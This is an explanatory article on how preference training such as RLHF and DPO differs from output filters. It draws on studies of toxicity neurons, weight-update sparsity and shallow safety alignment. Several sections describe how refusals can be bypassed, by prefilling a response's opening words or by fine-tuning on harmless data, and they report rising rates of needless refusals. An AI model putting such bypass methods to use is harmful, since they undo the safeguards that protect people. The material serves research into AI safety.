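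Best-of-N sampling also inspects the text and leaves the weights alone, but it selects the draft that the reward model ranks highest, with no threshold for rejecting it. If each draft has a 0.2 probability of being a C and the reward model ranks A above B above C, users who get the best of four drafts see a C only when all four are Cs, which has a probability of 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. Best-of-N sampling becomes a filter if the developer adds a rule for rejecting the top-ranked draft.

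Before drawing each token, many systems discard those below some probability, say 1%, and rescale the rest. Like a filter, this can make some outputs impossible without changing the weights, but it doesn't inspect what the text means. It discards a rare but correct word along with a rare insult, and keeps any undesired token that a prompt makes likely. It also doesn't reliably remove rare responses. A sequence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, has a probability of about one in 10,000, but every token is far above the cut-off.

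A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the user's message. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of a hidden introduction that presents what follows as a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, followed by two sample questions with answers. The natural continuation of such a text is an answer to the next question. A system prompt changes the probabilities of outputs, as preference training does, but leaves the weights unchanged, as a filter does. It does not inspect outputs, and copying the weights does not copy the prompt.

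Developers can also filter the training data, for example by removing texts about nerve agents before the base model learns from them. This is literally filtering, but it ends before the model is finished. It affects the weights by changing the data used to set them, and no component checks the outputs afterwards. Sharma and colleagues consider it less flexible than their classifiers, since a new rule would require retraining the base model.

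The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system is a filter even though it reads the model's own activations. It has its own parameters, W and b, it doesn't change the activations, and someone who copied only the model's weights would not have the probe.

### The argument that something must be blocking the output

People who have looked closely at chatbots sometimes reach the filter theory by reasoning. Their argument runs like this, with X standing for some undesired output:

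1. The base model can write X.
2. The model with preference training declines when someone asks for X.
3. Under a different prompt, X can reappear.
4. Therefore the trained model still produces X internally, and something blocks it on the way out.

The premises can all be true, and the third makes the argument persuasive. If a cleverly worded request brings X back, X must have been there all along, so it is natural to picture a barrier with a gap in it.

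But all three premises are true in the three-response example, which has no barrier. Training lowers the frequency of C from one response in five to about one in 7,500, and the differently worded prompt raises it to about one in four. The model draws tokens by the same process in every case. Similarly, a loaded die that shows a six once in 7,500 throws has no part that blocks sixes, and getting more sixes by throwing it differently would not be evidence of one.

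People mistake RLHF for an output filter when they assume that if a model can write something, it must be writing it even while it refuses. When a model begins a refusal, it has probabilities for the next token, not a finished copy of the text it was asked for. Once the refusal is under way, a continuation toward that text is unlikely.

Anyone with the weights can test which account is right. If a separate filter were responsible, the model's own probability of writing C would still be 0.20, and running the model without its surrounding software would bring C back at the old rate. Preference training lowers the probability itself, so it stays lower wherever the model runs.

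The argument above doesn't exclude one version of the theory, in which training builds a mechanism inside the network that recognizes certain requests and steers the response toward a refusal. It doesn't establish that version either, and only a study of the weights and activations could settle the matter. Even so, such a mechanism would affect what the model writes, rather than read a finished response and withhold it.

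### Where the confusion comes from

People mistake RLHF for an output filter partly because a reward model closely resembles one. It scores text as a classifier does, and Anthropic's output classifier is even built like a typical reward model. In a small experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the reward came from a toxicity classifier, the kind of program another developer might use to block comments on a website.

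A filter compares the score with a threshold and blocks text that fails, whereas RLHF uses the score to determine how the model's weights change. A reward model fitted to comparisons would need some adjustment before it could serve as a filter, because its scores are only meaningful relative to one another.

Refusals also make RLHF look like a filter. A trained model often declines in nearly the same words each time, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which resembles a prewritten error message. The model generates that sentence token by token, like any other. If raters consistently prefer a short apology to a harmful answer, training concentrates probability on a few phrasings of the apology. A filter's block message is prewritten, but it may be worded to sound like the model. A chemist using the 2025 system would have seen roughly equal numbers of model refusals and filter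 messages, with no easy way to tell them apart.

Specialists' own vocabulary adds to the confusion. Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. both count blocks by their filters in a "refusal rate". Anthropic writes that the 2025 filters made Claude "somewhat more likely to refuse" harmless questions, although the filters didn't change the model's weights. Shanahan points out that people use "large language model" both for the model itself and for the whole system around it. When the name covers the entire product, people can easily mistake a filter on the product for a property of the model.

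Shanahan writes in his paper that fine-tuning on human feedback has the potential to "filter out toxic language". A few lines later, he describes the result more exactly as still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". In his example, a model asked to complete a sentence about an invented politician, Boris Frump, might be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude insult before fine-tuning. If raters favor neutral answers, the fine-tuned model would call him "a well-known politician". Fine-tuning has made the neutral answer more probable than either the compliment or the insult, and no component has deleted anything.

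RLHF is still described as a filter. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, concludes that RLHF "acts more as a behavioral filter than fundamental value learning". It argues that training mainly affects the parts of a network involved in starting a response and setting its style, and leaves those for knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged. The survey cites *Linear representations of sentiment in large language models* (Tigges et al., 2023) for this claim, but that title names a different subject, so the claim needs other support before anyone relies on it.

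The metaphor of a "behavioral filter" is useful as a warning against assuming that a polite model has adopted its raters' values, or that a model that declines a request has lost the ability to fulfil it. The metaphor also has some mathematical basis, since perfect filtering with resampling is the limit of the reweighting formula.

Taken literally, the description of RLHF as a filter wrongly suggests that when a user sends a request, the model writes the bad answer first and a later step catches it. It also wrongly suggests that removing this step would restore the base model, and that training affects only the outputs someone wanted to stop. A perfect filter that rejects only C and resamples leaves the odds of A against B at 5 to 3, as they were in the reference model. Preference training with β at 0.5 raises them to about 91 to 1.

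## What changes in the weights

Preference training changes the values of a model's existing weights and adds no new ones, whereas an output filter has its own parameters, such as the W and b in Anthropic's probe. GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, has about 355 million weights both before and after preference training. Their arrangement and the software that runs the model also stay the same, and most of the values change only very slightly.

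No single weight represents an insult or a dangerous answer, so comparing individual weights before and after training reveals little. Researchers instead run the model with each set of weights and compare the intermediate computations that produce each token, or they measure how many weights changed and by how much.

### Neurons, activations and probes

For each token it reads, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium the list has 1,024 entries. Each of the model's 24 layers adds its output to these numbers, and after the last layer the model converts the totals into probabilities for the next token.

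Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, of which GPT-2 medium has 4,096 per layer. A neuron has two sets of weights, a key vector k and a value vector v. With x for the current list, it works like this:

activation m = f(x · k)

the neuron adds m × v to the list

To compute x · k, the model multiplies matching entries and sums the results, and f is a fixed function that brings large negative numbers close to zero. The key vector therefore determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it adds. Some value vectors make curse words more likely whenever their neurons are active. Newer models compute the activation somewhat differently, but their neurons still add m × v.

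To find the relevant neurons, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments they had held back. It works like the probe in Anthropic's filter, but here the researchers use its learned numbers as a direction that points toward "toxic" in the residual stream. Neurons whose value vectors point the same way are likely to promote toxic text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

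Lee and colleagues picked the 128 value vectors that most closely matched the probe. Several promoted obscenities, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors in the last layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

### A less toxic GPT-2

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on 24,576 response pairs. Both responses in a pair continued the same Wikipedia sentence. The preferred response was GPT-2's own most likely continuation, and GPT-2 generated the rejected one while the probe steered the model toward toxic text. Training stopped improving the model after about 6,000 pairs.

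On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after training. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

Given "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next token was an expletive. After training, "work" was first and "art" second, but the same expletive was still third.

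Every parameter Lee and colleagues compared, including the value vectors that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The neurons with those value vectors would still promote obscenities if they became active, but they were less active on the test prompts than before. Small changes elsewhere in the network had shifted the neurons' input, x, which lowered its dot product with their key vectors, x · k. Lee and colleagues describe this as an offset that bypasses the toxic vectors without removing them, and they found that the suppressed behavior could be reactivated.

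Such small changes can halve a toxicity score because each output depends on sums over many weights. Suppose a token's score is a sum of 1,000 terms, each a weight of size 0.1 times an activation of 1 or −1. If training moves every weight by 0.003 in whichever direction lowers the sum, the score falls by 3. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so the token's odds against any other token fall by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. If the changes are unrelated to the weights' original values, the cosine similarity between old and new weights is still about 0.9995.

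### Where most of the reduction comes from

Toxic neurons became less active and toxicity fell, but that doesn't establish how much of the fall the reduced activity caused. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured this in four models trained on the same pairs.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They first ran the DPO-trained model on the 1,199 prompts and recorded each neuron's average activation over 20 generated tokens. They then ran the original model while holding a chosen group of neurons at those averages. If that group fully explained the effect of training, the original model would become as mild as the trained one.

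They began with the 256 neurons that agreed best with the toxicity probe. In GPT-2 medium, patching them lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, a drop of 0.080. DPO had lowered it by 0.335, so these neurons account for 24% of the effect. (The starting score differs from the earlier 0.453 because Yang and colleagues used another scoring tool.)

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
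|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

The original explanation works best for the model Lee and colleagues developed it on, but even there it accounts for only a quarter of the effect.

The rest comes from shifts across all the neurons. After training, between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely canceled in each layer and left a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups. A neuron with a negative activation adds the opposite of its value vector, so both the vector's direction and the sign of the activation matter:

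| Value vector points | Activation before training | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Falls | Promotes toxic text less |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Falls further | Opposes toxic text more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | Opposes toxic text more |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | Promotes toxic text less |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the kind of neuron in the first row. When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups together, the original GPT-2 and Mistral became less toxic than their DPO-trained versions, and the other two models became almost as non-toxic as theirs.

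Patching could reduce toxicity more than DPO did because the four groups contain only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity. The patch left out nearly half of DPO's changes, which may serve a purpose. On a test of how well GPT-2's continuations match real Wikipedia text, patching the four groups lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas it was 0.195 after DPO. Some of that drop could also come from fixing neurons at their averages, which erases differences between prompts.

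Yang and colleagues found they could imitate DPO without training by adjusting activations during generation, based on the direction of each value vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241, but it lowered the score for matching real text from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it to 0.221. The method doesn't change the weights or check the output, so it is neither preference training nor output filtering.

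### How many weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models from before and after this stage of training. For several algorithms, including PPO and DPO, it reports that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed effectively unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The unchanged share after DPO was 81% for the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model and 95% for the 70-billion version.

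Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed entries. The exception was layer normalization, where the small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing through the network hardly changed. This even spread doesn't support Naseem's claim that training leaves the parts of a network for knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged, although counting changed weights can't establish what the changes do.

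Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes, which is the number of independent directions they span. If every row of a matrix of changes were a multiple of one row, the rank would be 1. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, forces the changes to have a low rank. In the four models they measured, the average rank was above 99% of the maximum, so the changes spanned nearly every possible direction. But tiny random changes to a fifth of the entries in a large matrix would almost always have nearly full rank too, so we can learn little from the result about which changes matter.

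They then repeated the training from the starting model, freezing every weight that had not changed in the first run. With DPO, 94% of the weights were effectively equal to those from the first run, and the average score on five tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 when all weights could change. The 94% includes the frozen weights, which had barely moved in the first run either, so the agreement is less striking than it looks.

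The experiment shows that this subset of weights is enough, but other subsets may be too. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that random subsets suffice for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though smaller subsets need higher learning rates to match full training. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026), Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng ranked weights before training by how sensitive the model's output probabilities were to each one. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the full improvement on a mathematics test, and the top 5% gave 99%. Random subsets of the same size did substantially worse. Both papers studied tasks that a program can check, so they are indirect evidence about human preferences.

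### Unchanged or rounded away

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. In their appendix, tightening that tolerance to 0.00000001 lowered the unchanged share from 81% to 52% for a Mistral model trained with PPO, and from 96% to 72% for the model with the highest share. The appendix also lists a model with only 53% unchanged at the original tolerance, well below the range they reported.

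With a fixed tolerance, a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken*. They instead compared the exact stored values, in models trained mostly on mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The gap between the two methods remained, but many of the reinforcement learning figures were lower than in the earlier count.

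Even an exact comparison can miss changes, because most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 1/256 of its value, or 0.00008, before the stored number changes. At a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003. Training software often keeps a more precise copy in which these steps add up, but the bfloat16 value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

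Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, meaning that training was pushing them to change, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran the same training in float32, a more precise format. The models performed identically, but no weights were left unchanged. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured rounding for DPO itself, on a model with a billion weights, and also notes that float32 updates can change every weight.

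Preference training therefore appears to leave most weights untouched largely because the number format rounds away small changes. Rounding alone can't explain the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight in the same format. Part of the difference comes from the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky say is usually lower in reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

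Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the training data. A model needs little adjustment if it trains on text it was already likely to write. DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81% for Tülu 3. But they relied partly on published models, so other training settings may also have differed.

Zhu and colleagues also compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, about 58% of the weights that visibly changed in either model of a pair changed in both, compared with roughly 44% expected by chance. Which weights visibly change therefore depends partly on the starting model.

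### Does the KL penalty keep the changes small?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the weights stay so similar after DPO "likely due to the KL divergence regularisation", which DPO builds into its loss to keep the model close to the reference model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that it made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged when it was used and 68.8% when it was not. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, also left most weights unchanged.

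Yang and colleagues were explaining how far the weights moved, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many moved by more than a set tolerance. A penalty could shrink every change without altering that count much.

The KL penalty also applies to output probabilities, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this by rotating some of a model's matrices so that the rotations canceled out. This changed the weights but left the outputs identical, so a KL penalty would have been zero. Conversely, tiny coordinated weight changes can alter a token's odds twentyfold, as in the earlier example. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot, while the total size of the weight changes accounted for only 34%.

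Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away, because it trains on the model's own responses, so each update starts from text the model already writes. In one set of experiments with no explicit penalty, models trained this way moved less from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, than models that learned from fixed examples.

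A similar explanation could apply to the toxicity experiment. The preferred responses there were GPT-2's own most likely continuations, so the model had little new to learn regardless of the penalty. Repeating that training with several values of β and comparing how far the weights moved each time would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Tracing refusals in a larger model

Unlike GPT-2's toxicity, which is largely a matter of word choice, a refusal depends on what the user asks for. Researchers often study refusals using features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to recognizable concepts, such as weapons.

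In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a partial map of the steps from a prompt to an output. They used these graphs to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing activations inside the model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

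Anthropic researchers traced how a model refused a request that spelled out "B O M B" and asked for instructions. In their graph, the separate letters led to the whole word, and then to features for bombs and weapons. These activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I" more probable as the first token. The model answered, "I do not provide instructions about creating explosives or weapons."

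According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a website that summarizes the Haiku study, the model's refusal feature combines features for specific harmful requests that it had learned in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. If so, later training could connect the model's existing knowledge of dangerous topics to a new response instead of building a detector for those topics from nothing.

This is some evidence for the version of the filter theory that places a refusal mechanism inside the network. In the traced example, though, the mechanism acts while the model is choosing its first word, before there is any harmful answer to block. The tracing also used a fully trained model, so it can't show how much of the mechanism came from preference training and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

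Comparing a model's features before and after training would help separate the stages, but the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic warns that a single comparison between two models can turn up thousands of features unique to one of them. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, by Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, studies refusals in two open models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights and calls the internal causes "poorly understood". Anthropic's post on the Haiku research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

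The most detailed before-and-after evidence still comes from Yang and colleagues' study of one behavior, toxic language, in four models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Studies that count changed weights cover much larger models but don't link the changes to particular outputs. Repeating the patching experiment on the leading models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would require those models' weights from both before and after preference training, which the companies don't publish.

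## What the training leaves in place

A model can stop writing something without losing the ability to write it. After DPO, GPT-2 medium still had the neurons that promote obscenities, but they were less active. Developers who plan to retrain a larger model or release its weights need to know whether its dangerous knowledge also remains after training.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes an output improbable, while removal takes away the model's ability to produce it. A model can still produce a suppressed output, just as someone who has given up swearing still knows the words.

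One can test whether training removed an ability by comparing the trained model with one that never learned the material. If training removed the ability, the two should do equally badly, and teaching them the material should take equally long. The test can't require a zero probability of success, since even a model that had never read any chemistry could write a correct synthesis by extraordinary luck.

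Refusals alone can't show whether training removed a model's knowledge, because a model that declines to answer and a model that doesn't know the answer both fail to give it. A better test is to change the model in a way that couldn't have taught it the answer. If a developer trains a chatbot further on recipes that contain nothing about explosives, and it starts giving correct answers about explosives, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. A failure to bring the answers back is weaker evidence, because the ability may be gone or the developer may not have made the right change.

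### Where in a response the probabilities change

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can lower it in different ways. Suppose training makes a 100-token harmful answer a thousand times less likely. It could cut the probability of the first token by a factor of 1,000 and leave the other 99 unchanged, or it could cut the probability of every token by about 7%. The DPO loss would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the complete response. But once the first token has been written, a model trained in the first way would continue the answer exactly as it did before training.

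In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured which tokens the training affects. They took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had another model write a harmful answer to each. At every token position in these answers, they gave a base model and its chat version the same preceding text and computed the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. They did this for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each paired with its chat version.

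In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The chat models had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the measurement reflects the combined effect of both stages.

Training also changes the later tokens of a response, but far less than the early ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the trained and base models was about 1.8 at early positions and fell to about 0.5 at late ones. If these figures use natural logarithms, a token drawn from the trained model is on average about six times as likely under that model as under the base model at the start of a response, and about 1.6 times as likely further in.

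The first few tokens of a response to a harmful request are usually a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To find out how much depends on such phrases, Qi and colleagues supplied them to the base models, which had no safety training, and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 then judged how many of the responses were harmful:

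| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time without being given any opening words. Base models are trained on text that contains many refusals, so they can complete a refusal once given its first few words. Any method that makes those words likely can therefore produce most of the visible effect of safety training.

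The change is also concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ranked tokens in safe responses to harmful questions by how much more probability Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave them than its base model did. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". They then added 5 to the scores of the top 50 tokens in the base model, which multiplies their odds relative to other tokens by about 148. The share of harmful responses fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while with the same boost for random tokens it was 35%. However, a boost that strong may also produce broken sentences, which count as safe.

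Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, confined the training to 50 common tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average share of harmful responses on seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while the average score on five tests of general ability rose from 68.90 to 69.17. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful responses fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The ability tests don't cover dangerous subjects, but training on so few common tokens probably didn't erase the models' knowledge of them.

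People have found many ways to bypass safety training, and Qi and colleagues argue that several of them work because the training changes little beyond the opening of a response.

### Why later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training text. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model gets no examples of this. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects rare outputs, and this also applies to rare continuations within a single response. Once the model opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely lowers the probability of continuing one.

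Bach and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. They argue that early tokens influence everything that follows, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens fades. They also counted the tokens that the base model favored more than the trained model did. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the KL divergence partly measures differences in style, which have little to do with safety.

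Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more exact argument. Once a refusal has begun, the base model would already continue it, so the remaining tokens are predictable and training has little to correct. The mathematics behind this is short. A model turns a score for each token into a probability, and if the correct next token has probability p, then

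rate at which log p rises with that token's score = 1 − p

When a token's probability is 0.05, the rate is 0.95, so training changes its score strongly. At a probability of 0.99, the rate is 0.01, and the token contributes almost nothing to the update.

The theorem built on this covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token of the training responses a probability above 1 − ε, and that this holds for any ε, however small. The gradient from each later token is then at most

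C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights. With ε at 0.01, the factor after C is about 0.14. If the training steps are also small enough, the trained model stays close to the base model at all the later positions.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5, but the theorem requires a value close to 1.

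When the probability is only 0.5, ε is also 0.5, and the factor after C becomes 2. The proof uses 2ε as an upper limit on how strongly the probabilities can respond to the scores. At ε = 0.5 that limit is 1, which no set of probabilities can exceed anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The average push on a later token's score, 1 − p, is still half of its maximum.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't verify the assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings express the same thing. That is fair, since a refusal can continue with either "I can't help with that" or "I'm unable to assist." But the theorem is about single tokens, and this defense would need one about groups of equivalent wordings. The measurements support the claim that the training signal is weaker for later tokens, but training could still change those tokens considerably.

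### Training that reaches further into the response

Qi and colleagues extended the change further into the response by training a model to recover from harmful openings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals. In half of the training samples, the response began as a harmful answer, broke off after up to 100 tokens and turned into a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve the rest of its behavior. After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions. Its helpfulness fell slightly, from a 51.8% to a 49.5% win rate on a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model.

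DPO can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 rejected responses. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression was 2.7 times as strong with the staged version as with standard DPO (9.0 versus 3.3, averaged across three models).

The lower figure shows that standard DPO did suppress tokens well past the opening. DPO trains on complete rejected responses, including late passages that a model might never write during reinforcement learning. But the 200 responses were the same kind of text as the training data, so the suppression may be weaker for other kinds of harmful text.

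A model's activations can also contain information that its output probabilities don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that interrupts a response with the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear probe then uses the activations at those tokens to detect whether the response is harmful. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly the probe could identify it. Activations at the response's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model may therefore represent its own text as harmful while its next-token probabilities still favor continuing it.

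In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the opening of a response matters most, so their model begins by writing a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version of the training, the researchers know in advance whether each conversation is harmful or harmless. The model gets a reward of 1 if it decides to refuse in a harmful conversation or comply in a harmless one, and then writes a reply. Otherwise it gets 0.

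| | Safe responses, before | Safe responses, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9% | 90.4% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

The safety figures are averages over five sets of harmful conversations, and the refusal figures come from a test called XSB. On XSTest, a second test of needless refusals, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Asking the models for the assessment without training them raised the safety averages to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. Training therefore accounted for most of the gain for Llama but a little under half for Qwen.

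According to Ma and colleagues, the training mainly affects the assessment and decision. The change is still concentrated near the start, which now contains a judgement about the request instead of a stock apology. The judgement is more text for the model to continue, and it makes a matching reply likely, but it can't block anything the way a filter's verdict can.

### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

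Companies often take a finished chat model and fine-tune it for a task of their own. Qi and colleagues did this with three harmless datasets and then measured how many of the 330 harmful instructions the models answered harmfully:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat, opening protected | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
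| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

After training on summaries, Llama gave harmful answers to about 77 of the instructions, up from about 5 before. Summaries of everyday conversations can't have taught it how to give those answers, so this is clear evidence that, in this model, the ability had been suppressed rather than removed.

Gemma, however, barely changed, and a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also changed little. Wang and colleagues trained it to sort news articles by topic, using 5,000 harmless examples. Its rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks went from 1.6% to 1.3%, from 3.0% to 2.5%, and from 7.0% to 8.0%. The difference from Llama could be due to their use of LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, or to the training answers, which were very short topic labels. Harmless data can weaken refusals badly or hardly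 at all, so a developer has to measure the effect for each combination of model, data and method.

The most likely mechanism again involves the opening tokens. A chat model gives high probability to its own habitual opening phrases. If every answer in the new data starts directly with a summary or a database query, the model gives those first tokens a low probability, so the 1 − p rule makes the push on them large. Refusals depend on the same positions. Qi and colleagues found that during fine-tuning on harmful data, the first tokens had the highest loss and their probabilities moved furthest from the original model's. They suggest that early tokens play a similar role with harmless data.

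The protected column in the table comes from a fine-tuning method that limits changes to the opening. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight:

weight = 2σ( β_t × [log P_chat(token) − log P(token)] )

P_chat is a token's probability under the original chat model, P is its probability under the model in training, and β_t sets the strength of the limit at position t. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the chat model, its weight at the third position is 0.02, so training has almost stopped raising the token's probability. At the thirtieth position, the weight is still 0.89.

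Llama learned the new tasks nearly as well under this limit. The largest gap was in mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues protect particular tokens instead of positions. Throughout the response, their method penalizes the model for shifting the probabilities of the 50 top-ranked tokens from their original values. In their main tests, some of the new training data was harmful. On one benchmark, Qwen answered 7.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 13.5% after fine-tuning with this method, and 45.5% after they fine-tuned it with Qi and colleagues' limit instead.

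Fine-tuning a model doesn't change an output filter that reads only text, because the filter has its own weights. If the developer uses a probe that reads the model's activations, they may have to fit it again, because fine-tuning changes those activations.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general reason why later training undoes earlier safety training. They call it elasticity, a model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment training did, can bring its behavior close to what it was before that training.

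Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Encoding a token that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well can also store it in little space. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity among everything it has learned. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset from pretraining, a small one from alignment, and a still smaller amount of new data. As the new data grows, compression gets worse for both of the older datasets. For the small one it gets worse faster, by a factor proportional to

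k = size of the pretraining data / size of the alignment data

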